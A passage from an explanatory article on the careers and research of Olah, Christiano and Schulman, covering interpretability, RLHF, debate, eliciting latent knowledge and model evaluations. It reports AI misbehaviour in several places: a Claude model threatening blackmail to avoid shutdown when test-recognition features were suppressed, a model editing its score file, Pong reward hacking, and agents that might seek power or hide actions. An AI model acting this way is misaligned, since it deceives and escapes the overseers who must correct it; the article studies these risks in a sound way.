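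Tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to include. Two models may also give the same helpful answers in every test, even though one computes what would help the user and the other computes what would earn it reward. They may behave differently once circumstances change, and developers could see the difference beforehand only by examining the models' internal workings. When Wiblin compared this to distributional shift, one of the five problems, Olah partly agreed but thought the term made his worry sound like a technical matter of robustness. He was more concerned about a capable system with a goal its users didn't want, and about failures that nobody had imagined.

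He described several degrees of success. At best, researchers would understand an advanced system completely and be confident that nothing in it was unsafe. If that proved too hard, they might understand one part, such as its social reasoning, well enough to tell whether it was manipulating someone. Failing that, they might catch some problems some of the time, giving developers another attempt before a bad system did damage. Even a few clear examples from weaker models could help people agree on what to do about stronger ones.

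### Feature visualisation at Google

A neural network passes information through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron produces a number, its activation, and the network's weights set how strongly one neuron affects another. To find out what a neuron in an image classifier responds to, a researcher can feed the network thousands of photographs and look at the ones that activate it most. But photographs often show several things at once, so if the top results all show dogs on lawns, the neuron may respond to dogs or to grass.

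Feature visualisation avoids this by constructing the image. The researcher starts with random noise, calculates how a slight change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation *a*, and adjusts the whole image *x* in the direction that raises *a*: *x* ← *x* + η ∂*a*/∂*x*, where η is a small step size. After many repetitions, the image shows an exaggerated version of whatever the neuron detects and contains only features that raised the activation.

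Feature visualization grew out of DeepDream, the hallucinatory pictures that Google published in 2015. Olah's colleague Alex Mordvintsev found the effect, and Olah dropped his other projects to work on it. The image they generated for the category "barbell" included arms. The network had learned that an arm is part of a barbell, a mistake that ordinary accuracy tests could easily miss if most photographs of barbells show someone lifting them. Olah felt that DeepDream had attracted attention before anyone understood it. He, Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert turned it into a research tool in "Feature Visualization", which Distill published in November 2017.

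Google gave Olah time, colleagues and a large image classifier, InceptionV1, when very few people were studying interpretability. He said his manager and Dean were both "incredibly supportive". He wanted to build a research group around what he called a very idiosyncratic vision, and to publish findings as the work went along. The three agreed, for reasons he did not give, that Google probably wasn't the best place for that. He was still publishing from Google in March 2018. A year later, "Activation Atlas", a joint paper by Google and OpenAI, listed him at OpenAI.

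### Circuits at OpenAI

At OpenAI, Olah founded the Clarity team. Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues published the team's best-known paper, "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits", in Distill in March 2020. Feature visualisation had shown what single neurons detect. The team wanted to know how a network builds complicated detectors out of simple ones, which required examining its weights.

Olah compared neurons to the variables in a computer program and weights to its instructions. A circuit is a small set of neurons and the weights that connect them. His favourite example recognises dogs' heads. InceptionV1 has one pathway for heads facing left and another for heads facing right. The two suppress each other at each stage, since a head can face only one way. The network then combines them into a neuron that responds to a dog's head facing either way. The team understood some circuits well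 enough to replace their weights with ones written by hand. They also found similar circuits in networks with different designs and training data, which suggested that findings about one network might apply to others.

OpenAI's models played little part in this work. InceptionV1 was a public Google network, already several years old. The move gave Olah a team that worked on his question full time. OpenAI also hosted Microscope, a website where anyone could look up what the neurons of several standard networks respond to.

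"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" (March 2021) is about CLIP, an OpenAI network that matches images to captions. Olah told 80,000 Hours that the work would have been impossible without access to state-of-the-art models. One neuron in CLIP responded to pictures of Spider-Man, drawings of him and his written name. The team found neurons for almost every trait that American law protects from discrimination, including pregnancy and disability. They also found that about 5% of the last layer dealt with geography, which Olah said he would never have guessed. Because some neurons responded to both objects and words, CLIP could mistake an apple for an iPod if somebody stuck a note reading "iPod" on it.

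These findings support Olah's point about failures no one has imagined, since few people would have thought to test an image classifier for bias against parents. But he said in the same interview that he knew of no case where such a discovery had led to a fix. The largest circuit anyone had understood carefully had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. He thought the method could probably scale, though he called himself "slightly delusionally optimistic" about it.

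### Features in a Claude model

Olah left OpenAI with the group around Amodei, who had lost trust in the company's leaders. He said his own reason for helping to found Anthropic was access to large models, which he thought companies would build whatever he did. Like Amodei, he believed that safety researchers had to study these models directly. For example, the largest models sometimes gave wrong answers to questions they answered correctly when the wording changed. He estimated that safety researchers who had to wait for other people's models worked one to three years behind, with academic laboratories at the slow end. Even a safety team inside a large company might lag by six months or a year unless it worked closely with the people training the models.

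Olah accepted that another company at the frontier could intensify the race, but thought safety research on the largest models might be so much more effective that the benefit would outweigh this. He gave a factor of 20 only as an illustration. Anthropic had 17 employees at the time, and he also spent part of the interview advertising its vacancies.

The work on Claude had to deal with *polysemanticity*, in which a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was *superposition*, in which a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept with a combination of neurons and reuses neurons across combinations. If so, studying neurons one at a time is the wrong approach.

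Dictionary learning tries to recover the combinations. In "Scaling Monosemanticity" (May 2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues, including Olah, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic was then selling. As the model reads a piece of text, each layer holds a long list of activations, *x*, for every word or part of a word. The researchers recorded these lists at a layer in the middle of the model. They then trained a second, simpler network to rewrite each list as a sum:

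*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here *b* is a constant. Each *d*ᵢ is a fixed pattern of activations, called a feature, and *f*ᵢ, which is never negative, measures how strongly the feature is present. Training penalises both the difference between the sum and the real *x* and the total strength of the features used. The second penalty makes the description *sparse*, meaning that most *f*ᵢ are zero for any given word. The researchers then read the passages where a feature was most active and worked out what it seemed to represent.

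The largest of their three dictionaries had about 34 million features, but about 65% of them never became active in a sample of ten million words and word parts, leaving roughly 12 million in use. On a typical word, fewer than 300 features were active, and these accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

To test whether a feature affected behaviour, the researchers amplified it. They set its *f*ᵢ to a chosen value, put the altered activations back into the model and ran the remaining layers. One feature was active on mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they set it to ten times its highest normal value, Claude answered a question about its physical form by claiming to be the bridge. Amplifying a feature that was active on scam emails made the model write one, which it would ordinarily refuse to do. These experiments are stronger evidence than a plausible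 label because they show that a feature influences what the model does. Anthropic made them possible by giving the team the weights of a commercial model and enough computing power to study it.

### The "global workspace" paper

Anthropic's researchers later traced how features combine into longer computations. Their paper "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" followed hidden reasoning steps and rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, according to *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how a model counts characters to determine where a line of text should end. Olah is a coauthor of that paper but not one of its three core contributors.

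In May 2026, Olah spoke at the Vatican, where the Pope was presenting an encyclical on AI. According to NDTV's *What Happens Inside AI's Mind Is "Mysterious, Unsettling"*, Olah said that he leads a team studying the internal structure of models and that the team keeps finding "things that are mysterious, even unsettling", including evidence of introspection.

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* in its Transformer Circuits series. In *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, Bownds (2026) credits the paper to Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and others. It belongs to the line of research that Olah began, but it is not evidence of what he was working on in 2026.

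The title refers to a theory in neuroscience. On this theory most of the brain's work happens in separate, unconscious processes, and a thought becomes conscious when it enters a small shared "workspace" that the other processes can use. The researchers looked for something similar in Claude by searching for activations that the model could readily put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the activations *h* at layer ℓ and position *t* in a text would change the final layer, at that position or any later one, *t*′. They averaged this effect over positions and a thousand prompts:

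*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final,*t*′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,*t*

Multiplying an activation by *J*_ℓ and passing the result through the model's normal output step gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce. Averaging over prompts removes effects specific to any one of them. Because the words come from the model's own vocabulary, researchers don't have to guess at labels as they do in dictionary learning.

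Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises the experiments. When the researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answered 8, and the lens showed "spider" partway through the computation, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. Such patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's activity. Without them, Claude still wrote fluently, but its performance on multi-step problems fell almost to zero.

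One experiment tested something close to the worry that Olah had described in 2021. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the role of an email assistant and discovered that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It never attempted blackmail, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed those patterns and others like them, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour may therefore have depended partly on recognising the test, which nobody could have learned from the test result alone. Suppressing activations can also disturb a model in other ways, so the experiment doesn't show how Sonnet 4.5 would act in a real office.

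### Can these methods show that a model is safe?

If researchers look inside a model and find nothing wrong, they may have missed a problem. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how optimism about dictionary learning faded in 2024 and 2025. Different teams mapped the same model and got different features. Features that had looked precise turned out to be vague. One labelled "God" might be active on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. For practical tasks such as detecting lies, dictionary learning generally did no better than simpler methods.

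Olah has raised the same doubt, remarking that much of a neural network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter" (quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*). *Verbalizable Representations* acknowledges that the Jacobian lens captures the workspace only approximately. In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, and its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly unreadable.

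Anthropic's answer is that an imperfect tool can still catch problems that other monitoring would miss. In checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, for example, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that held the score, while the lens showed "manipulation". This is one of the lesser kinds of success that Olah described in 2021, when he hoped for complete understanding but was prepared to settle for catching some problems. The answer is reasonable for a developer deciding what to investigate, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether to release a model, because a clean reading may only mean that the harmful computation is somewhere the lens can't detect it.

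Cammarata, Olah's coauthor on "Zoom In", thinks the outlook is better than this. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. He says that he and much of the field misread the early evidence for superposition, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything*. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job and another 7% had two. If he is right, researchers could go back to studying neurons directly, as the Clarity team did. Some readers announced that interpretability was nearly solved. Mowshowitz considers the work important but does not think it means that interpretability will be solved soon. Even if researchers knew the main job of most neurons, they would still have to work out what billions of connections do together.

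### Who can repeat the work

In 2021 Olah said that one of the pleasures of studying neural networks was that everyone could examine exactly the same one. A reader who doubted the dog-head circuit in InceptionV1, for example, could download the network and check the weights. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights secret, so nobody outside the company can repeat the experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet or Opus 4.6 without its help.

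Olah wanted Anthropic to keep its model weights secret, and said in the same interview that it urgently needed a security specialist because attackers would try to steal its models and misuse them. He also said the company would share its safety research, and to a large extent it has. Anthropic published the code for the Jacobian lens along with the paper, and the website Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration on models with public weights. Outsiders can therefore test the method, but they have to trust Anthropic's account of what it found in Claude.

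Anthropic invited neuroscientists, philosophers and interpretability researchers to write commentaries on the workspace paper. In one of these, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain that they exchanged several rounds of questions with Lindsey in May and June, and that the report changed partly in response before it was published. But any new information they got about Claude had to come from the people whose work they were assessing. Outside referees had reviewed Olah's earlier papers at Distill, which suspended publication in July 2021 because its volunteer editors were exhausted. The main results on Claude have since appeared on a website that Anthropic runs.

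Cammarata's audit suggests that researchers need a frontier developer less than Olah thought in 2021. Goodfire could study a large language model because Alibaba had released the weights, and Cammarata says that his conclusions extend to models with trillions of parameters. Open models can help to settle how neural networks work in general, but checking the next Claude model for anything hidden requires access to that model, which only Anthropic can give before its release.

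## Paul Christiano: OpenAI, a nonprofit, government and OpenAI's board

Paul Christiano has worked in more kinds of institution than any of his five coauthors. He finished his doctorate at Berkeley in 2017, joined OpenAI full time that year and led alignment research there until the end of January 2021. He then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. In April 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. On 9 September 2026 he announced that he was joining the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI.

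Christiano's doctorate was in learning theory, the mathematical study of what a program can learn from data. By 2015 he thought the simplest plausible route to alignment was to have people rate an AI system's actions and train the system towards the ones they rated highly. He expected difficulties later on, because the consequences of an action can be hard to judge and a system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to correct. Most machine-learning researchers he spoke to objected instead that human judgement cost too much to use for training, which he could test at OpenAI.

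### Learning a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for everything an agent does, but an agent may practise for thousands of hours, which is more than people can watch. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people judge a small sample of the agent's behaviour and trained a second network to predict how they would judge the rest. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The team came from OpenAI and DeepMind and included Amodei, who was then Christiano's manager. Christiano had considered starting with feedback generated by a program, but Amodei convinced him that a demonstration with real people would be more persuasive.

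The method's three parts run at the same time. The agent acts, and the software cuts its behaviour into clips one or two seconds long. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to choose. A network called the reward model learns from these choices to predict a reward for each moment of behaviour, and the agent trains by ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise that reward. As the agent changes, it produces new behaviour for people to compare.

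The researchers needed a rule connecting the reward model's numbers to people's choices. Let *R*₁ be the total predicted reward over the first clip and *R*₂ the total over the second. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is:

*P*(first preferred) = e^*R*₁ / (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂)

If *R*₁ is 2 and *R*₂ is 1, this comes to 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of 102 and 101 would give the same answer. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

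Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made more probable. The penalty for each comparison is −log *P*, where *P* is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second, so a surprising choice changes the model more. Because people make mistakes, the researchers assumed a 10% chance that any answer was random, which lowers the first clip's probability from 0.73 to 0.71 and caps the probability of any choice at 95%.

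Contractors provided most of the human feedback, typically taking three to five seconds per comparison. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder, though with 5,500 comparisons the agents learned a good deal on most of them. In Qbert the agent never beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

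The best-known experiment had no true reward to compare with. The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot, Hopper, to do backflips, which are easy to recognise but hard to specify in a formula. After 900 comparisons of clips, made in less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and do it again. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, so the contractors' results are better evidence of what ordinary raters can teach.

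The experiments also produced reward hacking. When the researchers gathered all their comparisons at the beginning of training, the reward model captured only part of what people wanted. One agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points without scoring any, and repeated the same long rally endlessly. The researchers prevented this by asking for new comparisons as the agent's behaviour changed. But that works only if people can see that something has gone wrong, and they may not be able to when an AI system writes a long program or gives advice on a subject they don't know.

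### Debate between AI systems

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a way for people to supervise answers they cannot check alone. Two AI agents, each trained to win, answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. If someone asks where to go on holiday, one agent, Alice, might say Alaska and the other, Bob, might say Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge might have chosen wrongly if the debate had stopped earlier, but needs to understand only the line of argument the debaters followed. The proposal depends on a claim about people, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the researchers said could be tested.

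The mathematical case comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Suppose Alice and Bob are debating how many primes are below a million, and the judge has time to test only one number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. In general, a judge who is limited to quick calculations and checks a single answer can handle the problems in the class NP. With perfect debaters, the same judge can handle PSPACE, a class believed to be far larger that includes perfect play in many board games. Irving and his coauthors called these results only analogies, since real debaters are not perfect and real judges are not algorithms.

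Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when debaters chose which pixels to reveal. Human arguments were harder to handle. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described the problem of *obfuscated arguments*, in which a dishonest debater builds an argument so long and complicated that the honest one cannot rebut it briefly. The theory had a related weakness, because the original proof allowed the honest debater exponential computation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed new rules under which a practical amount is enough, even against a dishonest debater with far more.

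Experiments with language models have since given debate some support. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges answered questions about short stories they could not read, and they did better when the debaters had trained to win. The test was narrow because each question had a known answer in a text the debaters could see, but it was closer to the proposal than the earlier experiment with six pixels of a digit.

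### Did RLHF make AI safer?

Christiano always meant to take RLHF beyond games and robots to language models. A first attempt in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI around then, built a larger team to work on this in 2018, and it finished its first project in 2019. Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind, and some of its members began applying the method to OpenAI's products. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF.

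Critics say that RLHF mainly helped to make AI a product. A model that merely continues text is awkward to use, while one trained on people's preferences follows instructions and is less likely to embarrass the company that sells it. If this brings in customers and investment, safety researchers have sped up the technology that worried them. Christiano considered this possibility in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, when somebody asked him to imagine that his research had turned out to be bad for the world and to explain why. He gave five explanations, roughly in order of plausibility, and the last was that what he called alignment had hastened dangerous AI by letting developers profit from it.

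Christiano defended his work on RLHF after ChatGPT's release. He argued that researchers could not make much progress on harder alignment problems until someone had built the basic solution. ML researchers have little reason to care about a speculative flaw in RLHF if nobody has tried it. Debate also needs much of the same machinery, especially a reward learned from judgements that are expensive to collect. He thought the commercial effect was small, because developers could have achieved nearly as much by training models on good examples of conversation. He guessed that his work at OpenAI, including his part in early language models, had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

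A critic in the same discussion estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and credited most of its success to RLHF. Christiano thought people were responding to a free and convenient chat window and to improvements in the underlying model that they had not noticed. He estimated that holding back ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, while the critic estimated eight to sixteen. The critic also pointed to the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023, which insulted users and had apparently not been trained with RLHF. Another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

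All of these figures are guesses. Christiano's most useful argument is that somebody would have developed RLHF soon anyway, but this reduces his credit as much as his blame. Safety researchers still got a head start on the problems that come after RLHF, though he says this was worth less than he had hoped. He had expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. He also thought critics had a better case against safety researchers for helping to train large language models at all.

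### Leaving OpenAI for theory

Christiano left within weeks of Amodei and Olah but gave a different reason. In his *AMA*, an online question session on 30 April and 1 May 2021, he said he wanted to return to conceptual and theoretical work, and that OpenAI was not the best place for it. He said he would probably have left sooner if he had not had to manage the team after Irving's departure. Anthropic's founders had some influence on the timing, because many of the people he talked to at OpenAI were leaving. He also thought it was a good time for his team to change managers, but admitted this might be a rationalisation.

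He did not complain about OpenAI's leaders and still recommended it to people who wanted to do applied alignment work. He thought the world needed strong teams inside companies to apply the best available methods to the most advanced models, because developers might fail through carelessness even if alignment was not especially hard. He had spent much of his time at OpenAI getting such a team started. By 2021 the team could continue under Jan Leike, one of his coauthors on the 2017 paper.

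Two years later Christiano told TIME much the same, adding that he had thought "a little bit" about influencing policy. He said companies would need outside pressure to behave responsibly, and it would help to have people whom others did not see as favoring a particular laboratory. But his main reason was that he wanted to do theory.

On 27 April 2021, Christiano announced the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit on which he was working full time (Christiano, 2021, *Announcing the alignment research center*). At first he was its only researcher. He had complete control of the research agenda. Amodei and Olah thought they had to be where the largest models were, but Christiano, as a theorist, could work almost anywhere. ARC had no frontier model of its own, so its discoveries would help only if AI companies adopted them. He thought there was a good chance that they would.

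### Eliciting latent knowledge

ARC's first technical report addressed a problem that RLHF and debate leave unsolved. An AI system may have information that its human supervisors lack, and they need a way to get the system to report it. ARC called this problem *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK, and described the core difficulty as learning to translate between the system's model of the world and a person's.

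The report imagines an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. A person watching the screen would believe the diamond was safe, even though the system had enough information to know it was gone. The developers could train the system to answer "Is the diamond still there?" on thousands of cases where they know the truth. But the system could answer all of those cases correctly either by reporting what it knows or by working out what a person looking at the screen would believe and reporting that. Both methods would score perfectly in training because the developers can only grade answers they can check. The methods give different answers when a person has been fooled, which is when an honest answer matters most.

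Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that rewarding correct answers in training doesn't favor a system that tells the truth over one that tells people what they think is true. If the labels contain human errors, the second system scores better because it reproduces them. Olah responded to a similar worry by looking inside the model, while Christiano wanted a training method that he could argue in advance would produce the honest system.

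ARC's researchers therefore worked largely on paper. One of them proposed a method, and the others looked for any plausible case in which it would produce the dishonest system. A single such case was enough to make them change the method or give it up. ARC also offered outsiders prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for proposals. In one round it assessed 30 proposals from 25 people, paid eight of them a total of $70,000, and published counterexamples to several general approaches.

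None of the winners solved the problem. In his 2021 question session, Christiano had estimated about a 50% chance of finding an algorithm that, on paper, should work for powerful systems. Most people around him thought he probably wouldn't succeed but were glad for him to try. The work has at least made the problem precise enough for other researchers to attack, but companies cannot yet use it to determine whether a model is honest before releasing it.

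### Testing models from outside the companies

Christiano started a second project at ARC that was much more relevant to the companies' immediate decisions. A team led by Barnes, his colleague from the debate research, tested whether new models had dangerous abilities. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that ARC had tested early versions of GPT-4 to find out whether it could copy itself and gather resources without human help. ARC found it ineffective at this, but the testers could not train the model further to bring out hidden abilities, and they did not have the version that OpenAI released.

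ARC tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but the companies decided whether to release them and how much ARC could see. TIME overstated ARC's role when it wrote that the companies asked ARC whether to release a model. Christiano told the magazine that the case for such tests was strong no matter who ran them, but that his good relations with people at both companies had made the arrangement particularly easy. A tester without such relations might have waited longer for access, but relying on them gives a tester a reason to be careful about what it publishes.

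The evaluations team separated from ARC at the end of 2023 and became METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit. Anthropic admitted METR employees to its offices in 2026. Christiano may therefore have left a larger institutional legacy in testing than in theory, although Barnes and her staff built the organisation and he left its work to them.

Christiano stepped down as a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in April 2024 to join the government, less than a year after Anthropic announced the arrangement.

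### The US AI Safety Institute

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), a staff page dated 17 April, lists Christiano's duties as head of AI safety. He would design and conduct tests of frontier models, mainly for abilities that might threaten national security. He would also help write guidance on such tests and on reducing the risks identified.

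In March 2024, before the government announced Christiano's appointment, VentureBeat reported that some NIST employees and scientists opposed it and were threatening to resign. Its anonymous sources feared that his links to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, would damage the agency's objectivity. Many people in that movement consider advanced AI a threat to human survival. SiliconANGLE (2024) noted in an article on the institute's new leaders that people had called Christiano a former AI "doomer".

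Christiano's views were unusual for a civil servant. In 2021, he guessed on the podcast AXRP that the possibility of failing to align AI made the future 10% to 20% worse in expectation. But few people had more experience of the work in his job description, and the alternative was to hire someone who had never tested a frontier model. The objection shows that a researcher's reasons for joining the field can count against him at an agency that needs to be seen as neutral.

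The institute could offer companies testing backed by government expertise in weapons and cyber security, which ARC could not. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary, and the institute, like ARC, had no power to demand access to a model or block its release.

The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, writes that its focus also shifted from safety towards standards and innovation, alongside a wider effort to loosen federal oversight. A later executive order asked developers to submit new models for review but did not require it. The centre has since been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super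 Intelligence (CAISSI).

Collin Burns became the centre's director in April 2026 and left within a week. According to NDTV, reports at the time suggested that officials had forced him out because he used to work at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, had run science agencies during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months, and the administration did not explain why. Arvind Raman, the Commerce Department official who oversees the centre, took over temporarily. If the reports about Burns are right, the centre has a serious recruitment problem, because many people who know how to test frontier models learned to do so at the companies that build them.

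The Associated Press reported on 8 November 2026, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, that the centre still had no permanent director. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. It had stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will let politicians soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

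The halt in publication may matter most. The centre had previously released assessments of several Chinese models, though NDTV noted that it revealed little about its methods. Unpublished government tests may still help officials and lead companies to fix faults before release, but the public cannot tell whether a test was thorough or whether the developer ignored the result.

### A seat at OpenAI

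By September 2026 Christiano was a Senior Tech Advisor at CAISI. He had also kept his connection with theory, and his undated profile at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, lists him as ARC's executive director. He then returned to OpenAI as one of the people who supervise it.

OpenAI now has two boards. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, controls OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that builds and sells the models. According to the Foundation's announcement, Christiano is a full director of the charity and sits on its Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a specialist in the robustness of AI models. He can follow the discussions of OpenAI Group's board as a non-voting observer. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* described him as joining both boards of directors, which overstates his role at the company.

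Christiano will have to exert most of his influence through the committee. When Kolter joined it in 2024, OpenAI said its job was to make recommendations on critical safety and security decisions, and Sam Altman was a member. The Foundation now says the committee governs safety and security practices across OpenAI, including the company. Under the terms OpenAI settled with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the committee can require safety measures, including halting a model's release. Christiano never had that kind of authority at ARC or in government, but he shares it with the other members, and the committee depends on OpenAI's staff for much of its information.

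In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) said he accepted because he thinks rapid progress in AI could lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control "in the very near term". He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Taken literally, these figures imply a risk of about 6% in each of the second and third years, if the world gets through the first. He cautioned that they express his beliefs and do not come from a precise model. They also can't be compared directly with his estimate on AXRP, which was of the expected damage to humanity's whole future, with no time limit.

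Christiano first argues that AI systems may soon be able to do all the work of AI research, which he thinks could happen in anywhere from several months to several years. That would intensify the recursive self-improvement that also worries Amodei. The size of the effect is uncertain, but he thinks it might bring more progress in algorithms within six months than the field has made in nearly a decade. Second, companies use reinforcement learning to train agents to get as much reward as they can. An agent might learn goals that merely went along with reward during training, and then seek power or hide what it had done in order to pursue them. He pointed to recent incidents as evidence that this is more than a theoretical possibility. The problem is related to, but more dangerous than, one he saw in 2017, when an agent in Pong satisfied its reward model without playing to win.

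Christiano said in the statement that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, reported the statement as a rebuke to OpenAI, but Christiano also wrote that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices in particular. He thinks an acceptable level of risk would require coordination within and between countries. In the meantime, developers can improve their safeguards, slow down where necessary and share evidence. He asked the rest of the world to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

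Christiano's request that people ignore appointments and look at results matters because his own appointment could mislead them. A respected safety researcher on the board makes a company look more careful, whether or not the board listens to him. Christiano had suggested in 2021 that one way his career might do harm was by providing "social cover for irresponsible projects" that only pretended to work on alignment. However, the public will see few of the results if the committee's decisions stay private.

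The other difficulty is that he joined OpenAI's board while working for CAISI, the government body that tests its models. The Foundation says in a footnote to its announcement that, as a government adviser, he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal from evaluations covers Anthropic's and Google's models too, so he cannot use a government test to help OpenAI or hurt a competitor. The Foundation describes his government job in the present tense, and he would not need to recuse himself if he had left it, although Axios wrote that he "served" at CAISI. Axios did not raise a conflict of interest in its report.

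Christiano's recusal covers only what he does from now on. He may have learned about other companies' unreleased models since 2024, and he will have to keep that knowledge out of the committee's discussions. The recusal also hurts the government, which had hired him to design and run tests of frontier models, because he can no longer take part in any of them.

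## John Schulman: OpenAI, Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab

John Schulman was the only one of the six already at OpenAI when "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared, and he stayed until August 2024, longer than any of his coauthors. After about six months at Anthropic, he joined Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, and he is its chief scientist. He is best known for a general training method that developers have used both to make AI systems more capable and to make them behave as people want.

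### Proximal policy optimisation

Schulman studied reinforcement learning as a doctoral student at Berkeley. The method was unstable at the time because an agent learns from experience it collects itself. One bad update can make it act badly, so it collects bad experience and may never recover. In 2015 Schulman and his colleagues published trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far any update can change the agent's behaviour. Christiano's team used it to train the simulated robots in their 2017 experiments with human feedback. It required complicated calculations, however, and in July 2017 Schulman and four others at OpenAI published a simpler method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which achieved much the same thing.

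PPO repeats a short cycle. The agent acts for a while according to its *policy*, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. The software then estimates each action's *advantage*, *A*, which is how much better things turned out than expected in that situation. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It goes over the same batch of experience several times, which is efficient but risks changing the policy too much based on a small sample.

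PPO limits this by comparing the new policy with the one that collected the experience. Let *r* be an action's new probability divided by its old one. Training maximises the average of:

min( *r*·*A*, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·*A* )

The clip function keeps *r* between the two limits, and ε is commonly 0.2. Suppose the agent had a 10% chance of taking an action that turned out well. Raising that chance to 12% improves the objective, but raising it further on the same batch does not. If the action turned out badly, lowering the chance below 8% brings no further improvement. After training on the batch, the agent collects new experience with its updated policy. The objective uses the smaller of the two quantities so that clipping doesn't stop training from correcting a probability that an update has moved in the wrong direction.

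PPO is a general training method and is not specific to safety. An agent trained with it will pursue whatever reward its designers choose, including a bad one. OpenAI used PPO to train the program that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019.

### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

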